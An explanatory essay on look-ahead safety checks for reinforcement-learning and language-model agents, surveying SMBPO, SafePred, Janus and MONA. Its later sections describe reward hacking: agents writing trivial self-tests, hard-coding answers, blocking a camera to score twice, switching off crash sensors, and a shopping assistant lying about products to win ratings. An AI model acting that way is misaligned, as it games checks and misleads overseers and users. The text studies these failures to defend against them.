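A violation, real or simulated, carries a penalty large enough to satisfy the condition given earlier. The critic uses ordinary one-step targets with $\gamma = 0.99$, so the 10-step simulation length doesn't limit its horizon. The simulated steps supply extra experience, including violations that never happened in the real environment. Ideally, each simulation would run longer than any doomed state takes to fail, so that every rollout from such a state would contain the violation. In the reported tests, 10 steps worked slightly better than 5.

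Thomas and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a more pessimistic version, in which the model predicts a set of possible next states and the critic uses the worst of them. If the set always contains the true next state, the pessimistic value is never higher than the true value. If rewards also lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is large enough, every action that leads to an unavoidable violation has a true value below 0. The agent can therefore safely take the action with the highest pessimistic value whenever that value is 0 or more.

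Far from the recorded states, the set has to be large to contain the truth, and then there may be no action that passes. The tested algorithm averages over the networks' predictions, because assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this algorithm.

The tests used four simulated robots. Three had to run without falling over, and the fourth had to run without touching the ground with its head. SMBPO earned at least as much reward as several methods that don't use a model, with far fewer violations. Part of that advantage probably comes from the model, which lets an agent learn from less real experience. The fairest comparison is with MBPO, the same algorithm without the penalty. MBPO learned about as quickly but had more violations, so the penalty contributed to safety. One SMBPO run took up to 72 hours on one graphics processor.

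### A critic at the end of the simulation

An agent can also simulate the future each time it is about to act, then use a cost critic to estimate the costs after the last simulated step. This gives an n-step target with simulated costs in place of observed ones.

For the car braking from 39 metres, a 15-step simulation contains no crash. It ends with the car 14.6 metres from the wall at 12.5 m/s, but the car needs 15.6 metres to stop. An accurate critic gives that state a value of $0.99^{18}$, or 0.83. Discounting this over the 15 simulated steps gives 0.72, the correct value for the car at 39 metres. The critic has to predict a crash only 19 steps ahead instead of 34, which in the corridor example would reduce the wait from 337 crashes to 187.

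*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, a 2023 paper by Alexander Goodall and Francesco Belardinelli, applies this to video games. Their agent learns a model of the game in a compressed form. Before each action, it simulates 512 futures of 15 steps under its normal policy and adds a critic's estimate at the end of each, to detect violations up to 30 steps (two seconds of play) ahead. If fewer than 99% of the futures look safe, a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, takes over.

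The experiment compared one agent trained with this check and one trained without it on each of two games. In Assault, violations during training fell from 11,726 to 8,579, and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. In Seaquest, violations fell from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040. Each condition had only one run, so the differences in score could easily be due to chance. The experiment also had no version without the critic, so it doesn't show whether looking beyond the fifteenth step helped.

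The settings suggest that the critic was of limited use. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a simulated future counts as unsafe only if its total cost reaches $0.999^{29}$, or 97%, of the cost of one violation. A critic that correctly estimated a 50% risk after the last simulated step would not trigger the check by itself. A violation that is sure to happen 60 steps away still has 94% of its full cost after discounting, so the critic would need to be accurate to within about 3% to distinguish it from one 30 steps away.

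### How model error grows

Each simulated step starts from the previous prediction, errors included. Suppose the model adds a new error of size $\varepsilon$ at every step, and the system multiplies any existing error by $L$. In the worst case, the error after $k$ steps is

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

The table gives this sum as a multiple of $\varepsilon$.

| Simulated steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
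|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 16 |
| 25 | 9.3 | 25 | 98 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |

A system that settles on its own, such as a pendulum with friction, has an $L$ below 1, and long simulations of it stay accurate. A robot losing its balance is closer to the case in the last column.

Even a small model error in a simple system can reverse a safety verdict. Suppose the model assumes that full braking slows the car by 5 m/s every second, but the brakes are worn and slow it by only 4.8 m/s. After one step of full braking from 20 m/s, the predicted position is wrong by a millimetre, which no ordinary test of the model would flag. After 40 steps, it is wrong by 1.6 metres. If the car starts braking 41 metres from the wall, the model predicts that it will stop with a metre to spare, but the real car hits the wall at 2.5 m/s.

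The second danger is that the simulation drifts into states unlike any in the training data, where each new error is larger. Thomas and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping rollouts short and starting them from recorded states. Simulating more futures doesn't help, because it only brings the estimate closer to the model's own probability, which is wrong if the model is wrong. With 512 futures, the share that look safe will be within 9 percentage points of that probability in all but about 1 case in 2,000.

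Ju and colleagues found that simulating even one step ahead can produce an inaccurate safety score. One version of their check used the standard simulator to predict the next state and then scored that state. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the predicted score sometimes dropped to about 0.5 while the score of the state that actually followed stayed near 1, and the filter made unnecessary corrections. A critic that scored the action directly, without a simulator, did better under pushes but worse when action noise was frequent.

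An agent that has to learn costs from experience must also predict them correctly. If its model was trained on data with no violations and predicts a cost of 0 for unsafe actions, as in the single-decision example, a longer simulation would only add more zeros to the predicted total.

### Forecasts for language-model agents

In 2026, several groups applied look-ahead to language-model agents that operate software. These agents can also do harm that appears only later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to replace the computer's own version of Python while setting up a programming project. The step solved the immediate problem but would have broken other programs that relied on the old version.

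SafePred has a second language model examine each action before the agent carries it out. This model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the recent steps and a list of safety rules. It predicts what the screen will show next and how the action will affect the task as a whole. It doesn't simulate the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable. If it predicts a rule violation, the agent has to revise its action and its plan.

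On OS-Harm, a set of tasks on a desktop computer, the agent kept to the rules in 99.0% of tasks with SafePred and 87.0% without any check. On WASP, where web pages contain malicious instructions, it did so in 97.6% of tasks with SafePred and 54.8% without. The agent also completed more tasks with SafePred on both.

Most of this improvement was on short-term risks, which is how Chen and colleagues classify every WASP task. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent followed the rules 93.2% of the time without a check and 100% of the time with SafePred, a difference of three tasks out of 44. A general instruction to be safe also achieved 100%, but the agent then completed almost none of the tasks. Removing SafePred's long-term forecast brought compliance back to about 93%, so the forecast seems to have made the difference in those few cases.

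Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, train a model specifically to forecast, using 75,180 partial records of simulated agents at work. The model first writes a summary of what will probably happen next, then uses it to judge whether the agent should continue. During training, half the reward for a summary depends on how well it matches what happened next, and half on whether it leads to the right judgement.

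On four benchmarks, attacks succeeded or agents behaved unsafely in 7.1% of cases on average with this model, in 23.0% with six other defences and in 39.7% with none. The largest gain was on LPS-Bench, which tests planning over long tasks. The rate there was 7.5%, compared with 32.3% for the best other defence. On the benchmark that also measured ordinary work, agents completed as many harmless tasks with the model as they did without a guard.

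An ablation provides better evidence that the forecasts mattered. When Xiong and colleagues left forecasting out of the training, the average rate on three of the benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 14.9%. Replacing the model's own forecast with a summary of the true future lowered the rate only from 7.2% to 5.2%. Janus also showed the usual trade-off between caution and completing tasks. Giving more weight to the judgement in the training reward reduced the rate to 3.4%, but agents then completed 46% of harmless tasks instead of 68%.

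### Do the forecasts make the agents safer?

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach more sceptically. It compared agents with no forecasts, agents that could ask for one, and agents whose actions had to pass a forecast-based check, on tasks in either office software or a simulated household. The table compares no forecasts with the compulsory check, on scales from 0 to 100.

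| Model | Safety, office tasks | Completion, office tasks | Safe successes, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

On office tasks, the compulsory check made all four models safer, though by very different amounts, and two of them completed noticeably less work. On household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited. The check used 6.3 times as many tokens on office tasks and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. Optional forecasts achieved little. Agents asked for one in at most 47% of office tasks and 16% of household tasks, and two of the four models became slightly less safe on office tasks.

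Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts alone on recorded runs, up to six actions ahead in the office and three in the household. Several models detected far fewer risky cases when forecasting beyond the first action, although the decline was not steady for every model. Their overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions are harmless. If one action in ten is risky, a forecaster that always predicts safety is right 90% of the time.

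In the most surprising experiment, the forecasts were replaced with bad ones. With Qwen3.5-27B on office tasks, the normal check gave a safety score of 85.1 and a completion score of 82.4. Replacing the forecasts with irrelevant text raised safety to 88.6 and lowered completion to 71.9. Replacing them with their opposites raised safety to 90.1 but lowered completion to 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule.

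A higher safety score is therefore poor evidence of foresight unless the agent also keeps completing its tasks. The content of forecasts can still be useful, since agents completed far more work with real forecasts than with inverted ones. But knowing the outcome of one action doesn't prevent a mistake several actions later. When Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and reported the actual result, safety was 84.7, no better than with ordinary forecasts.

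These results conflict less with SafePred and Janus than they appear to. In the main SafePred tests, the agent was GPT-4o and the forecaster was Qwen3-Max, a newer model, so some of the gain in completed tasks may have come from better advice in general. With four other forecasters, the agent completed 19% to 24% of OS-Harm tasks, close to the 22% it completed with no check. In the main tests by Zhao and colleagues, each agent's underlying model was also its forecaster. They did not test a model trained to forecast, like the one in Janus, and neither of the other two groups tested corrupted forecasts.

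### Hazards that give no warning

A forecast can use only what the agent has observed so far, whether it comes from labels, a simulation or a language model. Suppose a car passes parked vans, and a child is about to run out from behind one van in a hundred. If all the vans look the same, the best possible estimate of the chance that a child will run out is 1% at each van. A longer window can't separate the dangerous van from the others, and a threshold on the estimate will stop the car at every van or at none.

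Xiong and colleagues tested how much their model depends on evidence by showing it only the beginning of each run. Across three benchmarks, the average rate of successful attacks or unsafe behaviour was 28.0% when the model saw the first quarter of the run, 17.5% when it saw half and 7.2% when it saw the whole run. On LPS-Bench, where signs of a bad plan often emerge late, the rate with the first quarter was 49.8%, worse than one of the other defences. The real-robot tests of λ-Reachability fit the same pattern, since long horizons helped most against thrown balls, which the cameras could track.

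Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, looked for visible signs of danger while training agents to drive. They used CLIP, an existing model that measures how well an image matches a description. For each camera image, CLIP scores the match with phrases such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Ordinarily, the weight on cost rises only after the agent has exceeded its cost limit. Here it also rises when the average danger score is above a threshold:

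$$\text{weight} := \text{weight} + \eta_1(\text{cost} - \text{limit}) + \eta_2(\text{danger score} - \text{threshold}),$$

where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are step sizes. The score can thus make the agent more careful during training before it has had many collisions.

In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the method worked in medium traffic, where merging cars were visible several steps before a collision. The share of test episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 41% to 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 26 percentage points for the reduction. On the easy roads, traffic was sparse and the front camera rarely showed a collision coming before impact. The share there was 35% with the method and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

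Tetteh and Fleming did not vary visibility on its own, so something else about the easy roads may explain the result. CLIP also changed the rewards during training, so it is harder to credit the medium-traffic result to early warning alone. The method made little difference in a third, harder setting, which Tetteh and Fleming attribute mainly to unstable adjustment of the weight.

Hidden hazards can still have visible signs, such as the parked van that hides a child. If collisions in the records are more common beside parked vans than on open road, a critic can learn to assign a higher risk near every parked van, and the car can slow down before it knows whether anyone is there.

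## When a short horizon is the safer choice

A longer horizon helps an agent avoid distant costs, but it also helps it collect distant rewards. If the reward is flawed, the agent can use that foresight to work over several steps toward a high score that its designers would not want.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. A single-step hack is one undesired action that gets a high reward, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief and gets a good rating. A multi-step hack is an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary for the high total reward. For example, a trading program could first change how the system records losses, which earns nothing by itself, and then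 make reckless trades that now look profitable.

Multi-step hacks are usually harder to catch because there are more possible sequences than single actions, early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones, and a long sequence can lead to situations no human has seen before.

### Foresight from an overseer

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) adjusts each action only for the reward of that same step. Part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or another model.

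Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ with the highest

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots\right],$$

whereas MONA looks for the action with the highest

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the environment and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval.

MONA's objective resembles a one-step target with the overseer's forecast in place of the critic's estimate. But a critic learns from rewards that arrive later, so once it is fully trained, its estimates include the reward from any hack the agent has found, even if it learned only from one-step targets. The overseer judges an action without seeing its results, so it approves a plan only if the plan makes sense to it in advance.

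Good approval can make up for MONA's short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the long-run value of the next state under that policy. If the approval instead equals the next state's value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Both results measure success by the environment's reward. If that reward is flawed and the approval includes the reward a hack earns later, MONA learns the hack too.

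The main theorem in the MONA paper is about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable. An ordinary agent choosing an action has a control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only on the action's immediate result, its immediate reward, and the approval it receives.

The proof uses a diagram with arrows from the action to its immediate result, from that result to later states, and from each state to its reward. The agent has a control incentive over a variable exactly when the variable lies on a path from the action to a reward that counts towards the choice. Under MONA, later rewards don't count, so the agent has no control incentive over later states.

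The agent still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer within the current step. The theorem also describes what the training objective favours and does not guarantee how a trained network will behave.

### Tests that almost any program can pass

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which a second model scored for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote the program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 points per character of code. This imitates a situation in which developers can't check the work themselves and rely partly on the agent to check it.

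Farquhar and colleagues trained one version of the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and one with MONA, ten times each, on 649 problems. Both versions received the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also used the reward for the program to adjust how the model wrote tests.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Sorting took eight more characters, which carried a penalty of 0.016 points, so the ordinary agent had a small incentive to cheat even on an easy problem. The ordinary agent earned the higher reward in training but did worse on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

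The trivial tests were correct, so it isn't obvious why the MONA agent avoided them. Asked about this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, said his best guess was that the scoring model slightly preferred thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If both kinds of test had scored the same, MONA would have given the agent no reason to change its habits, good or bad, though the researchers did not run that version. MONA therefore needs an overseer who rates preparations for the hack slightly below honest work, even if the overseer can't recognise the hack itself.

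The experiment was also partly artificial, because the model was told in its prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. Without this prompt, it would have had little left to learn. Farquhar and colleagues think the prompt affected which strategies the model tried.

### A camera that the agent can block

The other experiment used a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earned 1 point for every box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera pointed at the hole along the bottom row and ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then score twice.

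Suppose the intended solution takes 6 steps and the hack takes 16. Their total rewards are 0.94 and 1.84, so an ordinary agent prefers the hack. The MONA agent's approval comes from the value of a policy that pushes in only one box. A first step towards the hole leaves 5 more steps and gets an approval of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for a step in the wrong direction, which leaves 7. Both steps have the same immediate reward, so the MONA agent heads for the hole.

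Farquhar and colleagues also tried versions between these extremes, in which the agent optimises the rewards of the next $M$ steps plus the approval at the end. Longer horizons made hacking more common. When they added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but even with a lot of noise some horizons gave good performance without hacking. When blocking the camera took more boxes, a longer horizon was safe. In practice a designer wouldn't know how long the shortest hack is, and would have to guess cautiously.

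The MONA researchers repeated the comparison with neural networks trained by PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their released data. The ordinary agent hacked the reward, by blocking the camera and scoring twice, in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. In another test, MONA started from a policy that always hacked and trained it to stop, which shows that the method does more than prevent the agent from discovering the hack.

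In these experiments the approval was perfect, because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already solved the task properly. Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on recorded runs. One predicted the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between them. The best version never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases.

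That result is weak evidence for MONA with learned approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The length penalty discouraged this, but MONA did not. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and fix if each step is small enough for the overseer to judge. For a very capable agent, this may require very small steps.

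Performance can suffer as well. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who judged the move in advance would probably have rejected it. Winning is perfectly defined in Go, so there is no reason to give up such moves there. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for tasks where the reward is unreliable and an undetected failure would be serious, but advise against using it on early 2025 systems.

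Reward hacking has since become a more practical problem. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), modern agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work, or exploit the tests themselves. MONA would help with only some of this, because it targets hacks that take multiple steps. Altering a test file and later running it is a multi-step hack for a coding agent whose steps are single commands, but hard-coding answers is a single-step hack if the agent's step is a whole finished program.

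The benefit can also disappear if the approval depends on what happens after the action. In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as approval for the first step. The agent soon learned to word its first step so that the copy would finish the hack. Asking better forecasters can cause a similar problem. Traders in a prediction market might foresee that a hack will earn a high reward and bet on it without telling the overseer that the reward is undeserved.

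Much current training aims for longer horizons instead. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents for long tasks, describes credit assignment (working out how much each step contributed to the final result) as a central technical problem. Better credit assignment gives an agent more useful feedback on these tasks. But if the final score rewards a hack, better credit assignment also more accurately identifies the steps that set up the hack, and training reinforces them.

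### The dispute over myopic training

In 2020, several years before MONA, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training has a serious drawback and no clear safety benefit. An overseer who has to judge an action immediately must predict its consequences, which is much harder than recognising a good outcome. To train a Go program this way, somebody would have to understand the value of each move before the program did. With ordinary training, the overseer can wait to rate an email until the reply shows whether it was a good one.

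Ngo also argued that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking. If $M(s,a)$ is the approval for each action, an ordinary agent with the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

has the same best policy as a myopic agent trained on $M$. For example, if an action has an approval of 10, the best action in the next state also has 10, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the equivalent reward is 1. If approval reflects long-term consequences, an agent may have to reason about those consequences to predict which action the overseer will approve.

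Ngo's main objection was about manipulation, and Filan put a version of it to Lindner. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan for the whole book includes propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer judges the opening paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If the imagined book persuades the overseer, the opening gets high approval and training reinforces the plan. An overseer who can't imagine the later text in such detail is harder to manipulate, but Ngo doubted that such an overseer could train an agent for detailed work. For instance, an overseer has to foresee where a particular rocket bolt will go to approve of making it.

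Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Shah agreed that myopic training doesn't guarantee short-sighted thinking, but argued that errors in approval are less dangerous than errors in reward. In one experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of this. Ngo answered that approval works when people already know what the agent should do, but that to train an agent that finds new strategies, the overseer has to rate actions by their expected outcomes, which brings back the problems of rewarding outcomes. Shah expected that overseers could use help from other AI systems to remain more capable than the agent they were judging.

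Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed to an exception. An agent trained to imitate its overseer gets no credit for persuading anyone, because it is scored only on how closely its actions match what the overseer would have done. Ngo accepted this but doubted that imitation could compete with other methods.

The MONA experiments settle part of the dispute. Ngo's formula shows that an equivalent ordinary reward exists, but a designer must already have the approval function to calculate it. With the rewards the designers actually had, the two kinds of training produced very different behaviour. The evidence supports Ngo on another point. Shah had suggested that an overseer could watch a whole run before rating each action, and Ngo replied that this would restore the incentive for long manipulative plans. Hacking did return when approval was based on the outcome of a completed run.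 Neither experiment had an overseer whom the agent could win over with an imagined future, so the objection about the novel remains untested.

### When the agent can influence the forecast

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that forecasts can be the weak point. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. People usually rate an answer before they know how things turn out, so the rating includes a forecast, and the chatbot can improve its rating by making that forecast more optimistic.

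Their main example is a shopping assistant. A customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacks the required feature. For a suitable product, it is the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. If the assistant says that one model has it, and the customer is 95% sure this is true, the customer expects a utility of about $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$ from buying it. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a utility of 0. Ratings given straight after the conversation therefore favour the lie, although the purchase's true utility is −1.

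The remedy is to simulate what happens next and show the result before asking for a rating. The simulator uses the actual product data, not what the assistant told the customer. It may make mistakes, but nothing the assistant says can change them, so the assistant has no incentive to mislead the customer about the product.

Liang and colleagues trained the assistants on ratings from another language model and tested them with 200 people. Half of the people used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained with hindsight.

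| | Immediate ratings | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at first, so nobody could tell from their immediate ratings that one assistant was misleading them. The later differences are large and statistically clear. However, the study covered only ten shopping scenarios with prepared answers, and the outcome was a simple fact about a product. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with long chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

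Their advice seems to contradict MONA, which keeps outcomes out of the approval, because the two groups worked on tasks with different faults. The shop had a sound measure of the outcome but an unreliable forecast from the customer, while the MONA experiments had a flawed measure and an overseer whose forecast was good enough. Farquhar and colleagues regard hindsight as a treatment for flattery, a single-step problem, that still lets agents game the outcome over several steps. A designer therefore has to ask whether the agent can more easily influence the forecast or the measure of the outcome, and neither method is enough if it can influence both.

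### Two horizons in one agent

The arguments for and against a long horizon mostly apply to different quantities, so the same agent can use a long horizon for estimating danger and a short one for optimising reward. A danger estimate needs a long horizon to detect a crash that is still 34 steps away. If the agent's reward is flawed, the agent may be safer when training optimises that reward over a short horizon.

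Suppose a delivery vehicle earns a point for each parcel that a camera counts. It has three options.

| Action | Points now | Points later | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the road | 1 | 0 | None |
| Cross the ice | 2 | 0 | Certain, on the 30th step |
| Turn the camera so that it counts parcels repeatedly | 0 | 50 | None |

A safety check forbids any action with an estimated cost above 0.1, and the vehicle takes the permitted action with the most points. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the true discounted cost of crossing the ice is 0.75. The vehicle's choice depends on both horizons.

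| | Danger estimate covers one step | Danger estimate covers the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Only present points count | Cross the ice | Take the road |
| Later points count too | Turn the camera | Turn the camera |

The vehicle takes the road only when its reward horizon is short and its danger horizon is long. The danger estimate can't prevent the camera trick because the trick doesn't lead to a crash. A real vehicle would also need approval for useful preparations, such as loading parcels, that earn no immediate reward.

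An agent can use the danger estimate as a penalty or check it against a limit. If it subtracts the estimated cost from its reward, it is again optimising something far ahead, and may gain from tampering with the crash sensor. Suppose that taking the road earns 1 point and carries a 5% risk of a later crash, the weight on cost is 30, and discounting is negligible. The road then scores $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. Switching off the sensor earns no points, but if the critic has learned that no recorded costs follow, it scores 0, so the agent prefers it. With a limit of 0.1 instead of a penalty, the road is allowed because its estimated cost is 0.05, and it still earns 1 point, so the agent has no reason to switch off the sensor.

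Researchers have separately tested most combinations of reward and danger horizons. Methods such as SMBPO use a discount factor near 1 for reward and safety penalties together. The receding-horizon critic for walking robots combines ordinary long-run reward with a danger window of 50 steps or fewer. MONA has a short reward horizon, and the overseer's approval can reflect distant dangers that the overseer foresees. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath added a critic that learns about danger from recorded accidents. Language-model forecasts of harm come close to such a long-range check, but researchers tested them on agents that were not being trained against them.

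The missing combination could also be open to hacking, because a cost critic learns from observed outcomes, and basing approval on outcomes brought hacking back in the MONA experiments. The board with the camera would be an easy place to investigate this. One could add a square from which the agent can't escape a later crash, give the agent a way to switch off the crash sensor, and compare a cost limit with a cost penalty.
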